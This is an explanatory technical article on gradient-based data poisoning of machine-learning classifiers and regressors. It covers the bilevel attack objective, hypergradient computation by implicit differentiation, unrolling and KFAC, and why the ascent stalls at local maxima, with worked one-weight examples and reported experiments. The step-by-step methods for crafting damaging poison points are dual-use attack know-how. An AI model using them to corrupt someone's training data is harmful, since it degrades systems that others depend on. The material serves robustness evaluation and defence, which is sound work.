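# Gradient-based data poisoning and the local maxima of the attacker's objective

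## What the attacker changes and what the attacker maximises

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, and someone else unknowingly trains the model on the mixture, so that it performs worse than it would have done on clean data. In gradient-based poisoning, the attacker starts with some initial choice of poisoned examples, calculates how a small change to each would alter the trained model's loss (a measure of how badly it performs), takes a small step in the most damaging direction, and repeats. This is a form of hill climbing, so it can stop at a local maximum, a choice of examples that no small permitted change would make more damaging, though a very different choice might. If defenders test a model with such an attack and see little damage, they can't tell from that result alone whether the model is robust or the search got stuck.

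### Training, loss and error

The makers of a spam filter collect a few thousand emails, and people mark each one as spam or legitimate. A program turns each email into a list of numbers, such as how often each of several hundred words occurs in it. These numbers are the email's features, $x$, and the mark is its label, $y$, which is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. A simple filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and flags the email if the total is positive. The weights are the model's parameters, $\theta$, and training is the search for weights that fit the marked emails well.

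The search needs a measure of fit. A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ assigns a number to each example, larger the worse the prediction, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training set, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularisation). People who use the filter care about something cruder, the share of emails it gets wrong. This is the 0-1 error, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write as

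$$L_{0\text{-}1}(\theta; D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x)\neq y],$$

where $D$ is a set of marked emails, $f_\theta(x)$ is the filter's verdict on email $x$, and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one.

A filter can fit its training emails and still do badly on new ones, so practitioners split their data into three sets. They use training data to fit the weights, held-out validation data to compare models while they can still make changes, and test data at the end to estimate performance in service. In poisoning research, the attacker tunes the poisoned examples against a clean validation set. Researchers then measure the damage on test data that played no part in the attack, to check that it harms more than the examples it was tuned on. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) describes an attack on a regression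 model with 100 training points, in which the attacker shifts the values to be predicted by at most 3% of their overall size. The validation error more than doubles from its clean value of 8.48, and the attack also harms performance on the test set.

The learner, in what follows, is the training procedure under attack together with the model it returns.

### Which harm, and by what means

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the errors the attacker wants. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants the filter to misclassify ordinary mail in general. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants errors only on chosen inputs, such as sending one company's invoices to the spam folder while everything else works as before. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples contain a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and are labelled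 "legitimate". The filter learns to associate the phrase with legitimate mail, and the attacker can later put it into any spam message. The discussion here covers only indiscriminate attacks.

Indiscriminate and targeted attacks differ little mathematically. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) covers both with one formula and changes only the clean data on which the attacker scores the model. In practice, indiscriminate attacks are harder because they have to change predictions on most inputs. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason indiscriminate attacks that carry over from one model to another are much harder to craft. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that ordinary monitoring of accuracy will usually reveal the damage from indiscriminate attacks, although the bad model may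 already be in service by then.

Attackers also differ in what they can change, and the most common assumption is that they can add examples but not alter existing ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider this the realistic case, because anyone can post material on the web, or send mail to a service that collects it, without breaking into a database. The examples an attacker adds or alters are called poison points, and the poisoning fraction $\varepsilon$ is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean training points. With 1,000 clean emails and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the attacker adds 30, which then make up 2.9% of the 1,030 emails. Koh and colleagues raised a linear spam filter's test error from 3% to 24% by adding only 3% to the Enron collection of emails, even though the defender first removed emails that looked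 anomalous.

An attacker with access to the stored data can replace examples instead. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats replacement separately from small bounded changes. Replacing 30 of the 1,000 emails gives the attacker slightly more influence than adding 30, because it also removes 30 honest emails.

Other work lets the attacker alter every training example, but only slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice in a picture. Lu and colleagues point out that this requires a break-in, unless the "attacker" is the data's owner, who wants to publish photographs and stop others from training on them. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples, but *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists four other names in use, including "availability attacks". *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses that name only for attacks that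 perturb the training set, which it distinguishes from indiscriminate poisoning, whereas NIST uses "availability poisoning" for indiscriminate attacks in general. Despite the shared name, an attacker who only adds points has to outweigh all the clean data, while one who poisons every example leaves no clean data to counteract the attack.

The attacker's control over labels is also limited. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, 2012) let the attacker choose a poison point's label, then hold it fixed while the features change. They concede that letting the attacker choose the label may be too generous. A spam filter, for example, treats its users' markings as correct, and an attacker who can send any email still can't control how users mark it.

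### What the attacker knows

Gradient-based attacks usually assume a well-informed attacker. Lu and colleagues distinguish three degrees of knowledge. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. A training-only attacker lacks the test data and uses a validation set instead. A training-data-only attacker does not know the model either and resorts to crude methods such as flipping labels, which often fail against deep neural networks. The attacks of Lu and colleagues and of Biggio and colleagues are both training-only, while Koh and colleagues give the attacker the test set.

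Few people think real attackers know this much. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but add that an attacker could collect a substitute set from the same source. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) extends the idea to a substitute model. The attacker trains this model, crafts the poison points against it, and hopes that they also work on the real one. The main argument for assuming full knowledge is that people in security want to know the worst case, because a learner that withstands an attacker who knows everything should withstand one who knows less.

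Biggio and Roli describe perfect-knowledge attacks as giving empirical upper bounds on the damage, which holds only if the search finds the best attack. If a perfect-knowledge attacker gets stuck at a local maximum, the measured damage is too low, and a less informed attacker who started from a different point could exceed it.

### The two-level problem

Write $D_{tr}$ for the $n$ clean training points, $D_p$ for the poison points and $D_{val}$ for the clean validation set. The attacker's problem is

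$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val}, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_p, \theta), \qquad |D_p| = \varepsilon n .$$

The attacker chooses the poison points to maximise the validation loss, given that the learner will minimise its training loss on clean and poisoned data together. $L$ is an average loss, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the learner's own objective, which may include a penalty on large weights. The learner's minimisation is the inner problem, and the attacker's maximisation, which contains it, is the outer problem. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. Lu and colleagues also describe it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply.

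The attacker does not change $\theta$ directly. Poison points affect the validation loss only through training, which makes the gradient laborious to compute. The attacker also gains nothing from high loss on the poison points themselves, since they are not in $D_{val}$. A learner that ignored thirty absurd poison emails would have a high loss on them but still sort real mail correctly.

A learner that estimates a single number shows the two levels at work. Suppose it has 100 recorded phone calls with an average length of 5 minutes and fits one number $\theta$ by minimising squared error, so that $\theta$ comes out as the average of whatever data it has. The attacker adds three fake calls, all of length $x$, and $x$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 10. The inner problem then has the solution

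$$\theta^*(x) = \frac{500 + 3x}{103}.$$

Let the calls in the validation set average 4.9 minutes. The validation loss is then $(\theta^*(x) - 4.9)^2$ plus a constant, which is the spread of the validation calls around their average. At $x = 10$ the estimate is 5.146 and the squared term is about 0.060. At $x = 0$ the estimate is 4.854 and the squared term is about 0.002. The term falls to zero between them, at $x \approx 1.57$. An attacker who starts with fake calls of two minutes and follows the gradient uphill will reach 10, the best choice available. One who starts at one minute will move the other way and stop at 0, a local maximum where the squared term is roughly a twenty-ninth of its value at 10. The outer problem therefore has a poor local maximum even though the inner problem is among the easiest of its kind.

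The symbol $\in$ in the formula allows for several equally good minimisers. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) proves that logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, has exactly one minimiser under any positive penalty on the squared weights, so each set of poison points has one definite validation loss. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and which minimum the learner reaches depends on the training run. The outer objective also varies between papers. Costa and colleagues score the attack on the clean training data, so the attacker doesn't need a validation set, but this measures harm on examples that the learner has seen.

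### Why the attacker climbs the loss and not the error

The attacker wants to raise the 0-1 error, which is how Koh and colleagues state the goal, but gradient ascent doesn't work on it. A tiny change to a poison point shifts the weights only slightly, and unless a validation email sits right at the decision boundary, no email's classification changes. The error therefore stays the same and its gradient is zero, which gives the attacker no direction to move in.

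The attacker can measure the shift with a loss function. An email's margin is $m = y\,\theta^\top x$, the filter's total multiplied by the true label, so a positive margin means a correct verdict. The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - m)$ and the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. If the attack pushes an email's margin from 0.4 down to 0.3, the hinge loss rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the logistic loss from 0.513 to 0.554. The verdict is still right, but the attacker can see that the last step helped. The logistic loss is smooth everywhere, but the hinge loss has a corner at $m = 1$, which Biggio and colleagues get around by computing the gradient only from validation points whose loss is above zero.

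Maximising loss is not the same as maximising error, because the two can rank a pair of models in opposite order. Suppose one poisoned filter classifies nine of ten validation emails comfortably right and the tenth wrong with a margin of −19. Its average hinge loss is 2 and its error is 10%. Another filter gets five comfortably right and five wrong, each of the five with a margin of −1, so its average hinge loss is 1 and its error is 50%. An attacker who maximises loss prefers the first filter, even though the second does no better than chance. This mismatch causes much of the later trouble with classifiers that give every input the same answer.

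The hinge loss can track the classification error closely in easy cases. Biggio and colleagues drew two clouds of 25 training points each in the plane, placed a single poison point at every position in a square, and retrained the model each time. They mapped the hinge loss and the classification error by the poison point's position, and the two maps matched closely.

### From worm signatures to a general formula

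Poisoning attacks predate the formula, and NIST dates the first known one to 2006, against a system that automatically generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter with emails that were plainly spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. After training on them, the filter began to flag legitimate messages. The attack relied on an insight into that particular filter and used no gradient. It also needed no control over labels, since anyone would have marked the emails as spam.

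Biggio, Nelson and Laskov replaced the insight with a procedure for attacking the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. The attacker copies an example of one class, gives it the other class's label, and then moves it step by step up the gradient of the hinge loss on a validation set, updating the trained model after each step. They tested this on classifiers trained to tell two handwritten digits apart from 100 images. In the runs they show, a single poison point raised the classification error from between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20%. The mislabelled copy had much less effect before it was moved. A training set of 100 is tiny, and the results varied a good deal from one random sample to the next, but the comparison with the unmoved copy isolates what the gradient contributed.

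Biggio and colleagues wrote down the outer objective and treated training as a condition that the solution must keep satisfying. Mei and Zhu (2015) stated the two-level problem explicitly for a broad family of learners in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. In their version, the attacker minimises the sum of a risk, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and an effort, which measures how much of the data had to change. The risk can include validation loss, though they did not use it in their experiments. For a set of 4,601 emails, they picked target weights that ignored the word "credit", a useful sign of spam, and looked for the smallest changes to the training emails that would produce those weights. Their method reached the target with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word's counts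 throughout.

Demontis and colleagues later derived the gradient for logistic regression with the validation loss as the objective, and Lu and colleagues used the same objective for neural networks. It is still the standard objective, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses it as a test problem for new optimisation methods. In November 2026 Costa and colleagues attacked logistic regression on eight data sets. Local search lowered the model's performance on most of them, but the team had difficulty certifying that no better attack existed, even with a formulation built for global optimisation.

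## How to differentiate the validation loss with respect to the training data

The hypergradient is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the training data. It shows an attacker which way to move each poison point to raise the loss, and it can be computed from one trained model. The attacker could get the same information by changing each feature slightly, retraining the model and measuring the change in loss, but with 20 poison emails of 54 features each, this would take 1,080 training runs for a single step.

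### Differentiating at the learner's minimum

Take a single poison point with features $x$ and a fixed label. The learner returns weights $\theta^*(x)$ at a minimum of the training loss, where the slope in every weight is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*(x), x) = 0 .$$

If the attacker moves the point, the training loss changes shape and the minimum shifts, but the slope at the new minimum is zero again. The equation therefore holds for every $x$, and the attacker can differentiate both sides:

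$$M + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = 0, \qquad M = \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta^2} .$$

$M$ is the mixed second derivative, the change in slope that comes from moving the point while the weights stay put. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in the weights, and $H\,d\theta^*/dx$ is the change in slope that comes from the weights' own shift. The two changes have to cancel, so $d\theta^*/dx = -H^{-1}M$, and the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

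$$\nabla_x L(D_{val}, \theta^*(x)) = -\,M^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(D_{val}, \theta^*) .$$

Mathematicians call this implicit differentiation, because it yields the derivative of $\theta^*$ without a formula for $\theta^*$. Mei and Zhu used it in their attacks on convex learners, and Demontis and colleagues give the version above for the validation loss. For kernel support vector machines, the gradient has an extra term, because their predictions depend directly on some of the training points.

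The product is easiest to read from right to left. $\nabla_\theta L$ has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the validation loss changes with that weight. The inverse Hessian converts a change in the training loss's gradient into a change in the learned weights. The same change in gradient moves the weights less where the training loss curves more steeply. $M$ holds the change in each weight's entry of that gradient per unit of change in each feature, so $M^\top$ converts from weights back to features. The minus sign is there because increasing the training loss's slope in a weight lowers the value at which that weight settles.

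The derivation requires a twice-differentiable training loss with an invertible Hessian. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights meets both conditions. The penalty makes the Hessian invertible by adding curvature in every direction. The attacker's changes must also be continuous, so Mei and Zhu exclude attacks that change class labels, since a label cannot change gradually from "spam" to "legitimate".

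### One weight, worked by hand

Suppose the clean data are 50 points at $(1, 1)$ and 50 at $(-1, -1)$, where the first number is the feature and the second is the value to predict. The model is $y = wx$, with a single weight, and the learner minimises squared error. Without poison it finds $w = 1$ and fits every point exactly. The attacker adds five copies of a point $(x, -1)$, which makes $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and moves all five together. The training loss, summed over the 105 points, is

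$$\mathcal{L}(w, x) = 100\,(w-1)^2 + 5\,(wx+1)^2 .$$

Its slope in $w$ is $200(w-1) + 10x(wx+1)$, and setting this to zero gives

$$w^*(x) = \frac{20 - x}{20 + x^2} .$$

The validation data follow the clean pattern, so the validation loss is $(1-w)^2$.

At $x = 1$ the learner returns $w^* = 19/21 \approx 0.905$, and the validation loss is 0.0091. Since this learner has an explicit solution, the attacker can differentiate it directly:

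$$\frac{dw^*}{dx} = -\frac{20 + 40x - x^2}{(20 + x^2)^2} = -\frac{59}{441} \approx -0.134 .$$

The slope of the validation loss in $w$ is $-2(1-w) \approx -0.190$. Multiplying the two gives a hypergradient of about 0.0255.

The general formula gives the same number without the explicit solution. The mixed second derivative is $20wx + 10 \approx 28.10$ and the Hessian is $200 + 10x^2 = 210$, so

$$-\,28.10 \times \frac{1}{210} \times (-0.190) \approx 0.0255 .$$

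The attacker can check the hypergradient by retraining. Moving the poison from 1 to 1.01 raises the validation loss by 0.000257, and the hypergradient predicts 0.000255. The clean points supply 200 of the Hessian's 210, so they are the main reason the weight moves so little. If the learner minimised the average loss instead of the sum, $M$ and $H$ would both shrink by a factor of 105, so the hypergradient would stay the same.

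### The ascent loop

In each round of the attack, the attacker trains the model on clean and poisoned data, computes the hypergradient at the trained weights, and moves the poison points a step in that direction. This step may give some features impossible values, such as a negative word count, so the attacker projects the points back into the permitted range, usually by setting each out-of-range value to the nearest limit. The rounds continue until one no longer raises the validation loss appreciably.

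In the one-weight example, let $x$ lie between −2 and 2, and let each step be ten times the hypergradient:

| Round | $x$ | $w$ after training | Validation loss | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.0091 | 0.0255 |
| 1 | 1.255 | 0.869 | 0.0172 | 0.0387 |
| 2 | 1.642 | 0.809 | 0.0365 | 0.0616 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 0.750 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |

The third step would have taken the points to 2.257, but the projection moves them back to 2. The hypergradient there is still positive, so any further step would also end at 2, and the loop stops. The validation loss is now almost seven times its starting value. An attacker who started at $x = -0.3$ would have moved in the opposite direction, towards a much lower maximum.

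Demontis and colleagues replace a crude fixed step size with a search for the best step in each round. They limit the search to 20 iterations and find that the attack usually converges after about a hundred rounds. Evaluating each trial step requires training a new model, so one poison point can take about 2,000 training runs. With several poison points, attackers commonly move one at a time, holding the others fixed, and make a few passes over the whole set.

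The projection guarantees only that the values are possible. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, found that points optimised with only this constraint end up far from genuine data, and that filtering out outliers removes much of the attack's effect on linear classifiers. They also note that the two-level problem is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method finds the best poison points in every case.

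### Solving for the inverse without computing it

With one weight, multiplying by the inverse Hessian just means dividing by 210. With $p$ weights, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) attacked a small image classifier with more than 450,000 weights. Its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and take up about 800 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

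The attacker needs only the product of the inverse with one vector, $\nabla_\theta L$. That product is the solution $v$ of the linear system $Hv = \nabla_\theta L$, and the hypergradient is then $-M^\top v$. Conjugate gradients is a standard iterative method for solving such systems. Each iteration multiplies $H$ by a vector $z$. The attacker can approximate this product without writing $H$ down by computing the gradient of the training loss at $\theta$ and at $\theta + hz$ for a small $h$, subtracting the first from the second, and dividing by $h$. An iteration therefore takes about as much computation as one or two ordinary gradients, and memory grows only in proportion to $p$.

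Even with conjugate gradients, the learner must have reached its minimum, because the derivation assumes that the slope of the training loss is zero. If training in the one-weight example stops early, at $w = 0.95$, the mixed derivative is 29, the validation slope is −0.1, and the formula gives 0.0138, little more than half the true value. Muñoz-González and colleagues raise this objection to using implicit differentiation for neural networks, because bringing the slope close enough to zero in every round would take too long.

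The method also slows down when the training loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* measures the effect on a linear regression with 100 data points. Ten iterations of conjugate gradients approximated the inverse Hessian with an error of 0.06% when the model had 10 weights and 7.8% when it had 500.

Alternatively, the attacker can approximate the inverse with the first few terms of the Neumann series, $I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$, which takes less computation. The series converges only if the attacker first scales the training loss so that no curvature is too large. Twenty terms gave errors of 2.2% and 24% in the same test. The crudest option keeps only the first term, which replaces $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix. This takes almost no computation, but it treats all weights as equally easy to move. In fact,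 if the training loss curves a hundred times more sharply in one weight than in another, the same push moves the second weight a hundred times as far.

### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and they estimate how the trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Paudice and colleagues describe their use in poisoning research, both to find suspicious examples and to choose which example to alter. Influence functions save the retraining, but they still contain the inverse Hessian, so the attacker has to combine them with a method such as conjugate gradients. Adding weight to an example $z$ shifts the weights in proportion to

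$$-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*; z) .$$

In the one-weight example at $x = 1$, the loss on one poison point has a slope of 3.81 in $w$. The estimated effect of adding a sixth copy is $-3.81/210 = -0.0181$, and retraining with six copies gives $-0.0180$. The estimate is good because one more copy barely changes the slope or the Hessian. A large change, such as adding a thousand copies, would alter both, so the attacker would have to retrain.

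In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang used influence functions to poison an image classifier built on a deep network. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that the attack froze every layer except the last, a logistic classifier, and altered the data used to train it. The inner problem was therefore convex, and the experiment did not show how the hypergradient behaves when every layer is trained.

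### Unrolling training and running it backwards

An attacker can also give up the assumption that training reaches a minimum and differentiate the steps that the learner actually takes. Under gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each new set of weights is the old set minus $\eta$ times the slope. Writing $S_t$ for the derivative of the weights after $t$ steps with respect to $x$, and $H_t$ and $M_t$ for the second derivatives at that stage, the update rule gives

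$$S_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,S_t - \eta M_t, \qquad S_0 = 0 .$$

This method is called unrolling. In the one-weight example with $\eta = 0.002$ and training from $w = 0$, five steps give $w = 0.845$ and a hypergradient of 0.0323, about a quarter too high. Ten steps give 0.901 and 0.0259, which is close to the exact hypergradient of 0.0255. The attacker doesn't need to compute an inverse, because the repeated steps approximate it. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the old derivative by $1 - 0.002 \times 210 = 0.58$, and the infinite sum $0.002\,(1 + 0.58 + 0.58^2 + \dots)$ is exactly $1/210$. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* shows that, in general, unrolling for infinitely many steps from the minimum reproduces the implicit formula, provided that each step brings nearby weights closer together.

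Carrying $S_t$ forwards takes a lot of computation and memory, since it has an entry for every pair of a weight and a feature. Attackers instead use reverse-mode differentiation, the method normally used to train neural networks. They start from the gradient of the validation loss at the final weights and work back through the training steps, which takes time proportional to the number of steps. However, the backward pass needs the weights at every intermediate step, and storing them all can exhaust memory.

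Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided storing the earlier weights by using back-gradient optimisation, a technique that other researchers had developed for tuning the settings of learning algorithms. It keeps only the final weights and recovers the earlier ones by adding back what gradient descent subtracted at each step. Their algorithm computes the slope at the later weights, so the recovered weights are close to the true ones only when the steps are small. In the one-weight example, stepping back from $w = 0.845$ gives 0.820, while the true previous weight was 0.802.

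They tested the attack on spam emails and on ransomware, a kind of malware that encrypts a victim's files. Each test used 100 training and 400 validation examples, and they averaged the results over ten random splits. They attacked two linear classifiers and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, using 80 to 200 unrolled steps depending on the learner. The attacker copied training points, flipped their labels and optimised up to 20 of them. When poison made up 15% of the spam data, the linear classifiers' error rose to as much as 30% and the network's to 25%. On ransomware, the network did about as badly as the linear classifiers. They also tested the attack on 1,000 handwritten digits from all ten classes. With fewer than 6% poison points, it nearly doubled the error of logistic regression and did far more damage than random label flips.

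Muñoz-González and colleagues also tested the attack on a convolutional network, the usual design for images. They trained it on 1,000 examples of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and added ten poison points optimised through all of its layers. The error rose only slightly, and the increase was not significant. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random flips raised it to 2.1%. They concluded that deep networks seem more resilient, at least in this simple case and with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. They called the lack of a wider evaluation the main limitation of their work.

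This experiment can't show whether the network is resilient to poisoning or the search failed to find effective poisoning points. The poisoned digits made for the network were visually indistinguishable from their starting images, while those made for logistic regression had changed visibly. The team suggests that the shape of the network's decision function may explain this difference. But the points would also stay close to where they began if the gradient ascent had stalled, and the search was small, with only ten points and two passes.

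Truncated unrolling is still used for simpler models too. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* estimates the hypergradient from a shortened training run, because implicit differentiation would require training the model fully each time. Later work differentiates exactly through far larger training runs.

### KFAC, an approximate Hessian that is cheap to invert

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) uses the implicit formula but replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. Researchers developed it to train neural networks faster, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* applies it to two-level problems.

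The method first replaces the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. It then ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature by combining two small matrices. One holds the average product of each pair of the layer's inputs, and the other holds the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. Inverting the combination requires only the inverses of the two small matrices. A layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has 78,400 weights, so its full block of the Hessian has about 6 billion entries, while the two small matrices have about 625,000 between them.

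These small matrices can still lack an inverse, so the method adds a small positive number to their diagonal entries, which is called damping. In the linear regression test above, KFAC's error was 0.76% at every size. That test favours KFAC, because KFAC matches the Hessian of a linear regression model exactly apart from sampling noise. Even so, ten iterations of conjugate gradients were more accurate at 10 and 100 weights.

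For the poisoning test, the team used the attack of Lu and colleagues but replaced its products with the Hessian with KFAC. The attacker added 3% poison points, which a generator network made from random noise, and the learner made 20 updates for each update of the generator. The team then trained a fresh model on the poisoned data. They also tried BOME, which uses only first derivatives, and simple label flipping. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs, with the attack's running time in brackets.

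| Learner and data | Clean accuracy | Hessian products | KFAC | BOME | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.34% | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 1.52 |
| Fully connected network, digits | 98.02% | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network, small colour photographs | 64.30% | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 0.17 |

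The approximate method did more damage in less time than the one that was supposed to be more faithful. The original attack therefore hadn't done as much damage as possible, even against logistic regression, whose inner problem is convex. The test doesn't show whether KFAC did better because its hypergradients were better or because its steps were steadier.

The KFAC team takes the two networks' smaller losses as a sign that more complex models are less vulnerable. The table supports this only weakly, because changing the method of differentiation alone multiplied the fully connected network's loss by 2.7, and another improvement in the search might produce a similar increase. In a separate test on unlearnable examples, a simpler attack that does not solve the two-level problem beat KFAC and took less than half an hour, while KFAC took 3.8 hours.

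### When the learner is not convex

A very small network is enough to break the implicit formula. Replace the single weight $w$ in the worked example with two weights in a row, so that the model is $y = uvx$. Its predictions depend only on the product $uv$, and the best product at $x = 1$ is still 0.905. Infinitely many pairs of weights achieve it, such as $u = 1$ with $v = 0.905$, or $u = 2$ with $v = 0.452$. Along this curve of equally good solutions the training loss is flat, so the Hessian

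$$H = 210\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & uv \\ uv & u^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a determinant of zero and no inverse. Yet the model's predictions respond to the poison exactly as before.

Damping fixes the problem in this case. Adding 10 to each diagonal entry, at the solution where $u = v$, gives a hypergradient of 0.0248 instead of 0.0255. This works because moving along the flat direction changes neither the predictions nor the validation loss. In larger networks, weights that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on validation data. The result of the damped formula then depends on the amount of damping, while the learner's actual response depends on where training started and when it stopped.

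The formula can also return a hypergradient at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the training loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so further training would carry the weights away. Conjugate gradients is not guaranteed to converge there because of the negative curvature. The Gauss-Newton matrix in KFAC removes the negative curvature, but it describes a training loss that differs from the real one. In practice, attackers on neural networks evaluate the implicit formula at whatever weights they have when training pauses, where the slope is usually not zero.

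Unrolling avoids these assumptions because it differentiates a particular sequence of training steps, whether or not they lead to a minimum. The resulting hypergradient applies to that sequence. If the learner starts from different random weights, it may settle in another valley of the training loss, where the same change to the poison points has a different effect. The hypergradient also can't be used to predict whether a larger change would move the learner into another valley, because it describes only how the weights shift under a very small change.

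## Where gradient ascent stops

Gradient ascent ends when another step no longer raises the validation loss appreciably. The attacker may then have reached a local maximum inside the permitted range, where the hypergradient is zero and every small move lowers the loss. The attacker may instead be on a plateau, a region where the hypergradient is zero or nearly zero throughout and small moves barely change the loss. The attack can also stop at the edge of the permitted range, where the hypergradient points outwards and the projection cancels each step. Such a point is still a local maximum, since no small permitted change raises the loss, but a wider range would let the attack continue. Sometimes there is no maximum, because the loss keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts towards a value it reaches only at infinity.

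A rule that stops the run when the gain becomes small, such as the one Biggio and colleagues use, can't tell these cases apart.

### The maxima of the one-weight example

In the one-weight example, the learner fits $y = wx$ to 50 clean points at $(1, 1)$, 50 at $(-1, -1)$ and five poison points at $(x, -1)$. Substituting its weight $w^*(x) = (20-x)/(20+x^2)$ into the validation loss gives

$$(1 - w^*)^2 = \left(\frac{x(x+1)}{20+x^2}\right)^2 .$$

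The loss is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = -1$, which divide the possible starting points into three groups. In the last column of the table, the model acts as a classifier that uses only the sign of its prediction.

| Start | Limits on $x$ | Ascent ends at | Weight $w$ | Validation loss | Clean points with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | none | towards −∞ | falls towards 0 | rises towards 1 | none |
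| Between −1 and 0 | none | −0.49 | 1.012 | 0.00015 | none |
| Above 0 | none | 40.5 | −0.012 | 1.025 | all |
| Below −1 | −10 to 10 | −10 | 0.250 | 0.563 | none |
| Between −1 and 0 | −10 to 10 | −0.49 | 1.012 | 0.00015 | none |
| Above 0 | −10 to 10 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.840 | none |

A weight of $-1/x$ would fit the five poison points exactly, and the learned weight falls between this value and the clean data's weight of 1. With the poison at −0.49, $-1/x$ is 2.02 and the learned weight is 1.012, which does almost no harm. When the poison is far to the left, $-1/x$ is positive but close to zero. Distant points strongly influence a squared-error fit, so the learned weight shrinks towards zero and the model predicts almost zero for every input. The loss approaches 1, but the weight stays positive, so every prediction keeps the right sign. When the poison is far to the right, $-1/x$ is negative,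 and the learned weight becomes negative once $x$ passes 20. Moving the poison further right increases its influence on the fit but brings $-1/x$ closer to zero, and these two effects balance at the peak, 40.5.

The run to the left would look like a success to an attacker who watched only the loss. At $x = -100$ the loss is 0.976, within 5% of the best possible value. The hypergradient there is about −0.0003, so a step of ten times the hypergradient moves the points by less than 0.003 and raises the loss by less than a millionth. Most stopping rules would end the run near this point. Yet the model still classifies every clean point correctly, while the model at $x = 40.5$ misclassifies all of them. In classification, the equivalent of a model whose output hardly depends on the input is a constant classifier.

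With $x$ limited to between −10 and 10, the weight never falls below 0.083, so no choice of $x$ produces a wrong sign and the 0-1 error is always zero. The attacker who starts above 0 finds the best available attack, with a loss of 0.840, while the attacker who starts between −1 and 0 misses almost all of the available loss. Someone who measured only the 0-1 error would see no difference between them.

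### Why a convex learner does not give a concave attack

Any local maximum of a concave function is also its global maximum, so gradient ascent with suitable steps can't get stuck at a lower point. The one-weight learner minimises a convex loss and has exactly one solution for every $x$. But that doesn't determine how the solution changes with $x$, which is what matters to the attacker.

The attacker's objective is not concave, partly because the attacker maximises a loss that is convex in the weights. In the phone-call example, the estimate changed linearly with the length of the fake calls, so the squared error was bowl-shaped, with a local maximum at each end of the permitted range.

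The learner's response can also be curved, because the attacker's features multiply the learner's weights. In the one-weight example, the minimum satisfies $200(w-1) + 10x(wx+1) = 0$, which contains the product $wx^2$. The poison positions 0 and −1 both give $w = 1$, but the position halfway between them gives $w = 1.012$. This curvature produces the small local maximum at −0.49.

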